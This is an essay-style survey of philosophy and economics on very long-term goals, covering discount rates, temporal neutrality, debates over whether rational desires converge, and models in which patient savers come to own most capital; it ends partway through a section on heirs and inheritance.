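# Do people pursue very long-term goals after reflection, and do rational agents converge on long time horizons?

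## What counts as a very long-term goal

A very long-term goal is an aim whose object lies more than about a century ahead, beyond the lives of nearly everyone now alive, and which shapes what the person who holds it does. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to lower the chance of human extinction over the next thousand years has such a goal. Philosophers and economists disagree about how goals like hers relate to good reasoning. On one view, sufficiently rational agents end up caring about the very distant future whatever they cared about at the start. This is the convergence claim. On the opposing view, how far ahead an agent cares is part of what it values, much as a taste for gardening is, and an agent can reason without a single mistake and still care about nothing that happens after next year. ("Agent" covers anyone or anything that makes choices in pursuit of ends.)

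### Believing, wishing, aiming and paying

"Caring about the future" can mean at least four things. Suppose a retired teacher tells a pollster that people living in the year 3000 matter as much as people living today. She is reporting a belief about value. She may also hope that their lives go well, though this hope may never affect her decisions. She has a goal once the distant outcome starts to influence her choices, for example when she chooses between two equally convenient charities by picking the one that keeps seeds in cold storage for later centuries. That choice requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show whether she would make one for the goal. If she gives the charity the money she had set aside for a new kitchen, the goal is strong enough to outweigh something she wanted for herself.

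A person can stop at any point in this progression or skip the beginning. For example, a builder may spend heavily to make his bridge last five hundred years, purely out of pride in his name, and have no opinion on whether the people who will cross it matter.

Even arguments for long-term concern leave a gap between believing that the long-run future matters and making sacrifices for it. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. They hold that, if there are no other consequences, one should save two people from torture a hundred years from now rather than one person ten years from now, because pain counts the same whenever it comes. Accepting this claim about importance doesn't commit a reader to a duty, because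 on some moral views people don't have to do whatever has the best effects. For example, a passer-by may decline to wade into a pond for a child's football, even if her joy would outweigh his ruined clothes. Greaves and colleagues therefore add the premise that one must take the best action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Someone could accept all of this and still not change how he lives. The same chapter describes most people and institutions as biased towards the short term.

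### Three ranges of time

Saving for a pension is a goal within a lifetime. Decades may pass between the first payment in and the last payment out, but the saver is also the beneficiary. When a woman of sixty plants a forest for her grandchildren, her goal falls in the next range, which runs up to about a century. She will not see the trees full grown, but she knows the people who will. The survival of humanity falls mostly in the range beyond a century. Its beneficiaries have not been born yet, and they will probably live after everyone who knew the planner has died.

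The line at a century is a convention. Greaves and colleagues also draw it there, and say that its exact position is unimportant. Real actions are harder to sort into the ranges, because one action can serve goals in several of them. For example, Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. A taxpayer who supports the system may be thinking of the trillions of people who could live later, or of her own children, who would die in the same impact. She has a very long-term goal if she would still want to pay after astronomers announced that the only dangerous asteroid was due in the year 2400. If she would lose interest, her goal was a nearer one, and any benefit to the distant future was a side effect.

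### The arithmetic of discounting

A time horizon is how far ahead outcomes still carry noticeable weight in an agent's choices. Economists usually describe the fading of that weight with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an outcome counts for less the later it comes, for whatever reason. If the rate stays the same every year, an outcome *t* years away keeps the weight

e^(−dt)

where *d* is the yearly rate and e is about 2.718. This is exponential discounting. (Observed choices often fit a hyperbolic curve better, one that is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones.)

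At a discount rate of 1% a year, *dt* for an outcome 1,000 years away is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The outcome keeps e^(−10), or roughly 0.005%, of its weight, so an agent with this rate would need a benefit about 22,000 times larger in a thousand years to make up for one forgone today. At a rate of 0.1%, *dt* is 1 and the outcome keeps about 37% of its weight, roughly 8,000 times as much as at 1%.

| Yearly rate | Weight after 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Years until the weight falls to 10% |
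|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.005% | about 230 |
| 3% | 41% | 5% | under a trillionth | about 77 |
| 5% | 22% | 0.7% | under a trillionth | about 46 |

The last column converts each discount rate into a time horizon, counting a weight of 10% as still noticeable. At 3% or 5%, the survival of humanity in the year 3000 has no practical weight. A very long-term goal therefore needs either a rate well under 1% or an object so valuable that even a tiny fraction of its value matters.

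Small differences in the discount rate have large consequences for policy. Greaves writes in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic and ethical literature, that the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely because Stern uses a rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus uses 5%. A benefit a century from now counts for about 25% as much as the same benefit today at Stern's rate, and less than 1% at Nordhaus's.

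Estimates of individuals' discount rates are far higher than either. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a mean annual rate of about 0.33 for adults, with a warning that such estimates carry massive uncertainty and depend on context. In the formula, a rate of 33% a year gives an outcome thirty years away a weight of 0.005%, the same weight the 1% discounter gives to the year 3000. Hardly anyone who applied that rate consistently would choose to pay into a pension, let alone plant a forest. Many people do both, which is a reason for caution about applying a rate estimated in one setting to whole decades.

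### What a discount rate hides

A discount rate mixes several reasons for giving later outcomes less weight, and only one of them is indifference to later people. That one is pure time preference: the part of the rate that is due to lateness alone. Growing wealth is another. Economists separate the two with the Ramsey equation, which Greaves writes as

r = δ + ηg

In the formula r = δ + ηg, r is the discount rate on goods, and δ is pure time preference, the discount applied to something just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. A French government report of 2005 set δ at zero, g at 2% and η at 2, which gave a rate of 4% for projects of under thirty years. With δ at zero, the report discounted a future euro only because its recipient would be richer. Greaves and colleagues point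 out that joy and pain do not lose value as people get richer, so a discount rate that is right for money may be quite wrong for lives.

Uncertainty about whether results will last can lead to exactly the same choices as pure time preference. Suppose Ruth thinks that people in the year 3000 matter as much as anyone, but that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out whatever she has achieved for them. Her work survives for *t* years with a probability of about e^(−0.01t), so she gives its results that weight. Karl expects his work to last forever, but his concern for people falls by 1% with each year that separates them from him, so he gives the results the same weight. Ruth and Karl will therefore make the same decision about any project of this sort. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows more generally that a risk-neutral person should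 discount exponentially when the risk of losing a reward is known and constant from year to year.

Ruth and Karl respond differently when the risk changes. If engineers show Ruth a vault that cuts the yearly danger to 0.1%, the weight she gives to the year 3000 rises from almost nothing to more than a third. Karl's weight doesn't change, because he already believed his work was safe. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) also separates risk from time preference. It compares the risk that a calamity destroys a project's benefits to the risk that a borrower defaults, and counts it in the description of the project's payoffs, apart from any preference about time. Which risk matters also depends on the goal. Someone saving for a pension has reason to discount for the chance of dying first, but someone who wants humanity to survive doesn't, unless the work would stop without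 her.

A short horizon and a steep discount rate are also hard to tell apart, because both can lead to the same spending. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* describes how a household that ignores everything beyond the next few years can spend its money in the same way as one that considers its whole life but discounts steeply at first. The match does not hold in all circumstances, so a researcher may be able to tell the two households apart by varying the circumstances. The horizon and the discount rate can also change separately. Institut Louis Bachelier's *Rational time preference and the life horizon* (2024) summarises work by the economists Luc Arrondel and André Masson, who treat the decision horizon as something that shifts with a person's life and surroundings. But the time preferences they measured in five waves of a French household survey, from 2007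 to 2020, stayed stable overall.

Even "more patient" has no single meaning. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, proposes that the more patient of two people is the one who loses proportionately less when a stream of good things arrives later. Over three or more periods, this is not always the person with the lower discount rate. Someone who discounts at 5% a year gives so little weight to benefits 100 years from now that she loses only 0.3% of a benefit's full value when it moves from year 100 to year 110. Someone who discounts at 1% gives those benefits more weight, so she loses 3.5%. Whitmeyer's definition therefore cannot rank some pairs of people by patience.

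In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney concludes that over horizons as long as those of climate policy, a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations it is supposed to represent. The same caution applies to inferring a person's values from her discount rate. Ruth and Karl would give the same answers on most questionnaires about delayed rewards, even though only Ruth cares about the year 3000.

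### Reflection and its varieties

Reflection is any process meant to improve a person's values or choices. It may consist of thinking for longer, learning more, vividly imagining the outcomes, weighing arguments, or removing inconsistencies among their existing beliefs and desires. These processes can lead to conflicting conclusions.

Suppose a landowner has an offer for her wood and is deciding whether to put it into a trust meant to last three hundred years instead. After a month's delay the money appeals to her less, and she leans towards the trust. Then she reads the histories of similar trusts, learns that most collapsed within eighty years, and leans towards selling. The reading has changed her estimate of what will work, but not necessarily her values. When she tries to picture the people who would benefit, she easily imagines her granddaughter walking under the trees but can't imagine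 anyone in 2300, so this exercise favours the middle range over the far one. A friend puts the torture case to her, and she finds that she cannot defend treating the later victims as less important. She now believes both that the date of a harm is irrelevant and that she owes nothing to anyone in 2300. These beliefs conflict, and consistency requires her to give one up but doesn't determine which. If she had talked to the friend before reading the histories, she might have reached a different conclusion.

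A person's reflective values are what that person would value after a specified process of reflection. The claim that someone would care about the distant future on reflection is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the process. Writers may be tempted to choose the process by its result, which assumes the conclusion they set out to show. For example, they might count thinking as real reflection only when it leads to concern for distant generations, or dismiss every such change of mind as the effect of a persuasive book.

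### Three separate questions

Surveys and records of what people do provide evidence about how common very long-term goals are now. Finding out whether reflection makes them more common requires comparing people before and after a particular kind of reflection. Whether rationality requires such goals is a matter for philosophical argument. The convergence claim is an especially strong form of the view that it does, because it applies to agents from every starting point.

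If nearly everyone in a valley helps maintain a shrine that their religion requires them to keep standing for ten thousand years, then very long-term goals are common there. But villagers who leave to study history might lose interest in the shrine, in which case that sort of reflection makes such goals rarer. And the fact that these goals are common does not show that a villager who never cared about the shrine has made a mistake.

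Suppose a thousand students spend a term reading and arguing about the far future, and the number with a very long-term goal rises from 50 to 400. That kind of reflection has made such goals more common among the students, but they may remain rare in the country at large, where few people take the course. The other 600 students may have followed every argument and still wanted other things. The 350 who changed may all have already loved humanity as a whole, and the reading extended that love to people in later centuries. If so, the reading would not have given a very long-term goal to a student who started without that love.

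Even if reason requires very long-term goals, people might not have them, just as people still misjudge odds long after mathematicians worked out the rules of probability. Conversely, the fact that people have a certain time horizon does not immediately show that they should have it. Greaves makes a similar point about η, remarking that the fact that people use a certain value does not immediately show that they or anyone else should use it.

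The third question also contains a gap, because reason might require temporal neutrality without requiring goals that outlive the person who holds them. Temporal neutrality is the principle that when something happens makes no difference in itself to how much it matters. A man who cares only about himself could satisfy it by counting his comfort at eighty as equal to his comfort at thirty and saving for his pension. An argument that reason forbids favouring the present would give him a goal that outlived him only if it were combined with some reason to care about other people.

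## The argument that reason requires concern for all times

A case for the convergence claim can't start from a love of humanity, because the claim covers agents who have none. It has to start from premises that any clear-headed agent would supposedly accept. Four of them would be enough:

1. When a benefit or harm occurs gives an agent no reason, in itself, to care about it more or less.
2. Who receives a benefit or harm gives an agent no such reason either.
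3. Some actions that people can take now make a large expected difference to lives more than a century away.
4. Every agent that reasons without error sees all this and acts on it, whatever it wanted to begin with.

Such an agent would acquire a very long-term goal as soon as it learned which actions those were. Each of the best-known arguments supports only part of the list.

### Neutrality within one life

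Philosophers usually defend temporal neutrality by looking at choices that affect only the chooser. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene describes a researcher who offers someone one cookie now or two tomorrow. The person could have good reasons to take the single cookie. The researcher may be lying, the cookies may go stale, or the person may not feel like eating tomorrow. Temporal neutrality allows for all of these reasons, since it only rules out caring less about something because it comes later. According to Greene, the person goes wrong if he also wants the single cookie simply because it comes sooner.

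Two principles in Sullivan's book *Time Biases* explain the mistake. The Success Principle is that a rational agent always prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. The Non-Arbitrariness Principle, which covers only choices about one's own good, is that a prudentially rational agent's preferences are "insensitive to arbitrary differences". Someone who takes one cookie now expects less pleasure overall than if he waited, so he violates the Success Principle. All he gets in exchange is an earlier date, which seems as arbitrary as the colour of the plate, since a cookie tastes the same on Monday as on Tuesday.

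He could answer that he does get something in exchange, pleasure that comes sooner, and that he happens to value this. His preferences at any one moment are consistent. The disagreement is then about whether a person's preferences can be criticised for anything other than inconsistency. Greene thinks that if they ever can be, they can be here, because the man accepts what he himself considers a worse life for the sake of a distinction he can't defend. A reader who thinks consistent preferences are beyond criticism has no reason to agree.

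The philosopher Craig Callender has objected that no real preference is about lateness alone. Nobody can look forward to next year without also expecting to be a year older and a year closer to death, so a ban on pure time preference would apply only to imaginary people. Greene replies that nearness can be one bad reason among several good ones. A customer who picks a fish and chip shop because it is likelier to give him food poisoning has a bad reason, even if he also picks it because it is cheap. Callender, in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, answers that reasons can't always be separated this way. He might skip a baseball game because the stadium is too far away, but the distance bothers him only because of the traffic. This makes it hard to prove that any particular person discounts for lateness, but it is no defense for someone who admits that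 he does.

Both utilitarians and their critics have defended temporal neutrality. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings next year "should be just as important to me as my feelings next minute". John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed, writing that rationality implies "an impartial concern for all parts of our life". *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes this as a rare point of agreement between Kantian and utilitarian philosophers. Callender adds that few philosophers, if any, have defended favouring an outcome because it is near. Temporal neutrality does not require people to spread good things evenly over their lives. A woman may prefer going from rags to riches over the reverse, because she can hold that preference throughout her life.

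But the argument from arbitrariness also counts against an attitude that most people find natural. In a kind of case Derek Parfit made famous, a patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether she had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it this afternoon. Most people in her place would hope they had already had the ten hours. That life contains nine more hours of pain, and its only advantage is that the pain is in the past. Most philosophers have criticised the bias towards the near but excused this bias towards the future. Greene and Sullivan's *Against Time Bias* (2015) argues that this combination is untenable, and that anyone who rejects near bias should accept complete temporal neutrality.

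Conversely, if the patient's hope is reasonable, then a preference can depend on when something happens without being irrational, and the man with the cookie may not be irrational either. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, writes that common sense accepts some ways of caring about time and rejects others, but that these attitudes are surprisingly hard to justify.

Writers on both sides have tried to explain away the other side's intuitions. Greene suggests that sensitivity to nearness may have evolved as a rough guide to probability, because near rewards are usually more certain. If so, that sensitivity would carry no weight of its own. The economist Strotz (1955) wrote in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that anyone who finds all discounting foolish must have had very strong training as a child, which changed his tastes. Neither explanation settles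 much, because an attitude with an unflattering origin may still be correct.

### From later selves to later people

Someone who cares only about themselves can be neutral between times, and these defences give them no reason to care about what happens after they die. Sidgwick's sentence compares one person's feelings at two dates. Rawls presents the point as being about "the case of an individual", and the Success Principle concerns the rest of the agent's own life. Sidgwick and Rawls both thought that people should care about others too, but that conclusion requires a further argument.

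Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare humanity to an imprudent teenager. A teenager's big decisions, such as what to study, matter mostly for how they affect the rest of his life, and humanity's present choices also matter mostly for their later effects. But self-interest gives the teenager a reason to care about the years he is neglecting, because he will live through them, whereas nobody alive today expects to live in the year 3000. To make the comparison work, one has to treat humanity as a single agent with one long life or give each living person some reason to care about strangers.

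This extra assumption is easy to miss. In the torture case from Greaves and colleagues, the one victim in ten years and the two in a hundred are all strangers, so the reader is already choosing impartially between persons and has only the numbers and dates to weigh. Suppose instead that the victim in ten years is the reader's son, and she saves him. She does so because she gives her son more weight than strangers at every date, not because she discounts for time. She would still save him if all three were due to suffer on the same day.

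The opposite combination is also possible. An official might count everyone alive at a given time equally, whatever their class or country, and still discount all welfare at 5% a year. So an agent can be impartial between persons without being neutral between times, or the reverse.

An agent can have a very long-term goal without being fully impartial. A clan chief might care only about his own descendants, but as much about the fortieth generation as about the first. His goal comes from an attachment that other agents may lack. An argument meant for every agent, including one with no descendants or affections, must rest on a reason to care about others that doesn't depend on already caring about someone. Impartiality between persons is the obvious candidate.

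One argument for impartiality starts from temporal neutrality. The prudent egoist thinks it arbitrary to favour today over next year. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked why it isn't just as arbitrary for him to favour himself over his neighbour. The egoist may reply that his own toothache hurts him and his neighbour's doesn't. But next year's toothache doesn't hurt him now either. If he says that it will still be his, he still has to justify the assumption that it matters whose pain it is but not when it occurs.

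Strotz's view of a person makes the egoist's position harder still to defend. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and he compared them to a family of brothers with an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income and then dies. If a person's later selves are like younger brothers, saving for old age is already a kind of concern for others.

However, accepting the parallel can either widen or narrow an agent's concern. If someone decides that his self of next year is as separate from him as his neighbour is, he may start to care about his neighbour, or he may stop caring about next year. He treats the two cases alike either way, but the second response shortens his time horizon.

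For an agent who accepts both kinds of neutrality, the rest of the argument depends mostly on the size of the future. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting for the billion years in which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so survival would mean 10^17 lives, and a 0.1% chance of survival gives an expected 10^14, or 100 trillion. With a future of that size, the asteroid defence, which cuts the risk of extinction by one in two million, is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $400 each. By comparison, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with malaria bednets costs around $4,000.

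Almost all of this advantage depends on temporal neutrality. With a pure time preference of only 1% a year, the 10^17 lives would together count for about as much as ten billion lives today, a ten-millionth of the total.

The sum also assumes that an action's effects last. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a putting green on a windy day. The wind blows the ball back and forth, so most pushes make no lasting difference, but a ball that drops into the hole stays there. Extinction is like the hole, so an action that prevents it affects everything afterwards.

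Whether extinction would be so bad depends on another moral assumption. On a person-affecting view, what matters is making people's lives good rather than creating more good lives, so an empty future might be no great loss. Greaves and colleagues accept this but argue that people with such views should still try to improve the far future for whoever exists then, for instance by working on climate change or the values of advanced AI systems.

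Perfect neutrality between times causes problems if the future has no end. Strotz objects that the economist Frank Ramsey's proposal to give all dates equal weight becomes meaningless when someone has to divide a limited stock of goods among endless generations, because an equal share for each would be nothing. Greene makes a related exception for an immortal who could always enjoy a bigger splurge by waiting longer. Such a person would wait for ever, so Greene would allow him a very slight bias towards the near. This exception does not justify ordinary short-sightedness, because it applies only to an eternal life.

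### What consistency rules out

Many economists don't want to criticise anyone's preferences for their content. They have argued instead that some ways of discounting set an agent at odds with herself. Consider Nina, a hyperbolic discounter. She values a reward of size *A* that is *D* years away at

A / (1 + D)

If she can have 100 now or 160 in a year, the 100 is worth 100/1 = 100 to her and the 160 is worth 160/2 = 80, so she takes the 100. If both delays are ten years longer, the smaller reward is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the larger one 160/12, or about 13.3, so she plans to wait for the 160. But after ten years, with nothing else changed, she faces the original choice and takes the 100. Her preference switches eight months before the smaller reward is due, when both rewards are worth 60 to her.

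A trader who knew this could make money from Nina. Suppose she holds a claim to 100 in ten years. She would pay a small fee to exchange it for a claim to 160 in eleven years, and ten years later she would pay another to exchange it back. She would end up with the 100 she was originally due, less two fees.

Many people answer questions as Nina would. *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2003) reports that most people seem to prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year. Callender points out that someone who gives both answers in one sitting reverses her preference only if she takes the $100 when the year is up. Few experiments have brought people back to find out whether they do.

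Strotz asked which discounters will keep to their plans however often they reconsider them. He assumed that the weight of an outcome depends only on how far away it is. Suppose a woman in 1956 divides her savings between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 she will confirm the division only if the two years still have the same importance relative to each other. In 1956 they were one and two years away, and in 1957 they are zero and one year away. The weight must therefore shrink by the same proportion between year zero and year one as between year one and year two. The same reasoning applies to every later pair of years, so an outcome *t* years away must have the weight

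k^t

where *k* is the share of an outcome's weight that remains after each year of delay. This is exponential discounting, and Strotz proved that no other curve guarantees that an agent will confirm her plans.

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" about a person in conflict with himself over time, as long as he takes the conflict into account. Such a person can bind himself in advance. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have let him earn interest. A person who can't bind himself can reject any plan he knows he won't follow.

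Strotz's result doesn't determine *k*, which is the decisive limit on the argument from consistency. Otto, for example, halves the value of everything for each year of delay, so he values 100 now at 100 and 160 in a year at 80. If both are delayed ten more years, he values them at about 0.098 and 0.078. The smaller reward is worth 1.25 times as much to him as the larger one, however long both are delayed. He therefore never reverses a plan just because time passes, and the trader can't catch him as he caught Nina. But an outcome a little over three years away has only 10% of its full weight for Otto, and one a century away has less than a trillion-trillionth.

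Nina is inconsistent, but she looks much further ahead. She gives an outcome a century away about 1% of the weight she would give it now, and one a thousand years away about 0.1%. A consistent agent who discounts at 1% a year would give the later outcome about a twentieth of the weight Nina does.

Making Nina consistent could therefore shorten her horizon. Strotz proposed that a person who can't bind her later selves should replace her discount curve with the exponential curve that has the same slope at the present moment. Nina's curve starts so steeply that, under the new curve, an outcome would keep only 37% of its weight with each year of delay, compared with 50% for Otto. Later economists rejected the proposal as a general solution, but Nina could still become consistent by adopting any other constant rate, including Otto's, and consistency gives her no reason to choose a low one.

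Callender reaches a similar limit by examining temporal neutrality. He separates two of its demands: that a person's preferences shouldn't depend on which moment is the present, and that they shouldn't depend on the calendar date. Together with standard assumptions about choice, these lead to a constant discount rate, but the rate may be steep, zero or negative. A zero rate requires the further demand that the length of a delay make no difference. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer it even if the blue car came at once and the red one in a hundred years. Callender suspects that nobody can defend this further demand without criticising what people prefer, and in other work he doubts that reason requires even a constant rate.

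Greene, who wants a rate of zero, agrees that consistency is the wrong tool for getting there. He imagines a campaigner for flat taxes who quotes an anarchist's attack on taxation. The anarchist wants no taxes at all, so his argument does nothing for a flat rate over a progressive one. In the same way, the claim that dates are arbitrary is an argument against all discounting, and it gives Otto's steady rate no advantage over Nina's changing one. (Uncertainty about the right discount rate raises a separate argument, in which the lowest candidate rate gains influence as the distance grows.)

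### Whether rational desires converge

Perhaps a richer kind of reasoning could change what Otto wants. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to be somewhat confident that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He also claimed, more radically, that without such convergence there would be no normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favour of an act. Sobel (1999) rejects Smith's arguments for both claims in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*

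For Smith, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding the means to one's ends, imagining the options properly, being free of depression or apathy, and trying to make one's desires coherent and justified as a whole. In *Converging on values*, another reply to Smith, Hubin (1999) argues that any convergence in people's desires would have to come mostly from deliberation rather than from shared true beliefs. Facts about what a welfare policy achieves may reconcile two people who both want to reduce poverty, but are unlikely to reconcile people who want different things for their own sake.

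Hubin also describes a case in which the search for coherence might succeed. Two people want their friends to flourish and don't care about strangers. When they try to bring their desires under general principles, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and they come to want everyone to flourish. The convergence claim is most plausible when this example is extended to time. If the two people also find no relevant difference between strangers alive today and strangers in 2400, they will care about both and may acquire a very long-term goal.

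Whether the two people come to agree depends on where they start. Hubin contrasts them with a pair in which one person wants others to flourish for its own sake and the other wants others to suffer and die. He sees no reason why any amount of fact and reflection should lead that pair to agree. If no real person is like the second one, that is a lucky fact about human nature, but Smith's claim covers every conceivable rational agent.

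Deliberation may even make people's views diverge. Two voters who differ slightly over income tax might both learn more and think harder, until one wants radical equality and the other wants a free market with hardly any state. Hubin adds that a single set of desires could develop into any of several equally coherent sets, just as many theories can fit the same observations. A woman who loves her village might come to love all villagers now living, or her own village in every century. If both outcomes are equally coherent, deliberation doesn't determine how far into the future she should care.

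Smith's evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it helped to end disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's. He thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Sobel replies that past agreement often had other causes. Some of the arguments contained errors of fact or logic, some were aimed at people in no position to object, and others persuaded people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Religious authority also produced much agreement, but it wouldn't have the same influence on deliberators who didn't accept it. To support his claim, Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of good arguments.

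The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing desires to a priori beliefs, which people can justify without observation, as they do in mathematics. It argues that we have as much reason to expect coherent sets of desires to converge as we have to expect coherent sets of a priori beliefs to converge. The analogy works best for someone who already thinks that a priori truth consists in what everyone would agree on after reflection. Others will say that when two mathematicians contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken, whether or not they ever agree. But if Otto cares about next week and his neighbour cares about the year 2400, the difference in what they want doesn't show that either is mistaken.

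The dispute over tastes is especially relevant to time horizons. Smith accepts that fully rational people may differ over beer and wine. He treats a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to visit the wine bar. Sobel argues that this move has limits, using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation in which he likes it. He also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even in a situation in which he would want to be. Sobel concludes that Smith needs all rational agents to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ideals with no moral content, such as always dressing fashionably.

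Rational agents could treat concern for the year 3000 as a taste or as an ideal. If they treat it as a taste, they can agree that anyone with Otto's preferences should follow them. Their desires then converge in Smith's sense, but Otto still looks three years ahead. If they treat it as an ideal, Otto has to come to share it, and Smith has not identified a step of reasoning that would lead him to do so. Convergence also doesn't favour a long horizon by itself. Smith's thesis is about desires in general, and it is consistent with all rational agents ending up indifferent to everything after their own deaths.

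His more radical claim is that there are no normative reasons without convergence. Sobel points out that disagreement among rational agents would then leave a person with no reason to avoid pain or to choose the ice cream he likes, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously. Even if one accepts the claim, it makes convergence more important without making it more likely.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

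The convergence claim depends mostly on impartiality between persons, and on the assumption that reasoning can make an agent impartial who wasn't already. Temporal neutrality is also necessary, since a steep discounter could care about everyone equally and still ignore the year 3000. But it isn't sufficient, because an egoist who weighs all times equally can ignore that year too. A defender could write impartiality into the definition of a rational agent. Convergence would then follow, by what Hubin calls a trick "too easy to be worth doing", and Otto would count as irrational even though nobody had found an error in his thinking. The philosopher Sharon Street has described coherent eccentrics, agents with bizarre values and no inconsistency to correct, and the argument gives them no reason to change their values either.

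The argument has much more force for someone who already cares about strangers for their own sake. If she gives money to save the lives of people she will never meet, but nothing to protect people in 2400, she needs to explain the difference. She may have a good explanation, such as doubting that her money would do any good over four centuries, or thinking that she owes more to people whose lives overlap with hers. But she can't comfortably say that the later people matter less because of when they live.

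## The argument that the lowest discount rate wins in the long run

Otto, who halves the value of everything for each year of delay, can listen to every argument for long-term concern without changing his preferences, but he will probably run out of money. People who spend less now have more later, so after enough centuries patient families could own nearly everything without having persuaded anyone. Agents with low discount rates would then make most decisions about the far future. Long time horizons would have prevailed through selection, which wouldn't support the convergence claim because no agent would have changed what it cares about.

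### How patient families come to own the capital

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) considers families that last forever and differ in how steeply they discount future enjoyment. A family keeps saving while the interest rate is above its discount rate, because its savings grow faster than it discounts the future. If the interest rate is below its discount rate, the family spends its capital and then borrows as much as it can. Ramsey assumed that some finite income would give a family all the enjoyment it could have, which he called bliss, and that no family could survive below a certain minimum. The economy could settle only when no family was still getting richer or poorer. He concluded that society would then consist of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

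Ramsey's thrifty class contains every family whose discount rate is below the rate of interest. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the starker result that only the households with the lowest discount rate own any capital in the long run. As patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls until it equals the lowest discount rate in the population. At that return everyone else would rather spend than save, so they run down their savings and live on their wages.

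A simplified case gives an idea of the time this takes. Let savings always earn 5% a year, and let everyone have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their spending adds the same amount to their well-being. This sets η to 1 in the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, so a saver's wealth and spending both grow at the rate

g = r − δ

Savers with a discount rate of 1% therefore get 4% richer every year, and savers with a rate of 3% get 2% richer. The patient group gains 2% a year on the other. If it starts with 1% of all wealth, the other group has 99 times as much, and the two draw level after

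ln 99 / 0.02 ≈ 230 years

After another 230 years the patient group owns 99% of everything.

The 5% return doesn't affect these dates, because it adds the same amount to both growth rates, but it does affect how rich the less patient group becomes. At 5%, that group is 99 times as rich after 230 years as at the start, even though its share has fallen to a half. The group becomes poorer only if the return drops below its discount rate, as happens in Becker's model.

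Selection also slows down as discount rates approach zero, because its speed depends on the differences between rates, and those shrink. Savers with a discount rate of 0.1% a year who start with a hundredth of the wealth of savers at 0.2% would need about 4,600 years to catch up. Selection can't produce a discount rate lower than the lowest one somebody already has.

In Ramsey's and Becker's models, people foresee the course of the economy correctly. Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval (2013), in *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop this assumption and reach the same result. Their investors have logarithmic utility, live on random dividends from a single asset, and know nothing about each other's preferences or holdings. Each period, the ratio of two investors' holdings is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors. A discount factor is the share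 of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes one period later. If two investors start with equal holdings and have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7, the more patient one owns more than 95% of the asset after ten periods. The more patient investor eventually owns almost all of the asset, however small the difference in discount factors.

However, wrong beliefs can cancel the advantage of patience. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, discount factors and beliefs together determine who keeps any wealth in the long run. Suppose the patient savers in the example stake all their savings each year on the toss of a fair coin, and wrongly believe that heads has a 60% chance. If everyone bets in proportion to their beliefs, as people with logarithmic utility do,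 the patient group's wealth relative to a well-informed group's rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails. One head and one tail leave it 4% behind after two years, which roughly cancels the two percentage points a year it gains from patience. Blume and Easley also find that when markets are incomplete, so that people can't insure against some events, the shape of people's utility functions can help determine who keeps wealth.

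### Death, heirs, taxes and default

In all these models, families or investors behave like a single immortal person. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start work without capital and spend all their savings before they die. He found that the most patient people do not take over in that case. They lend to impatient people, but each generation starts again with nothing. Over fifty years of saving, someone who discounts at 1% pulls ahead of someone who discounts at 3% by a factor of about 2.7, but does not pass that lead on to the next generation.

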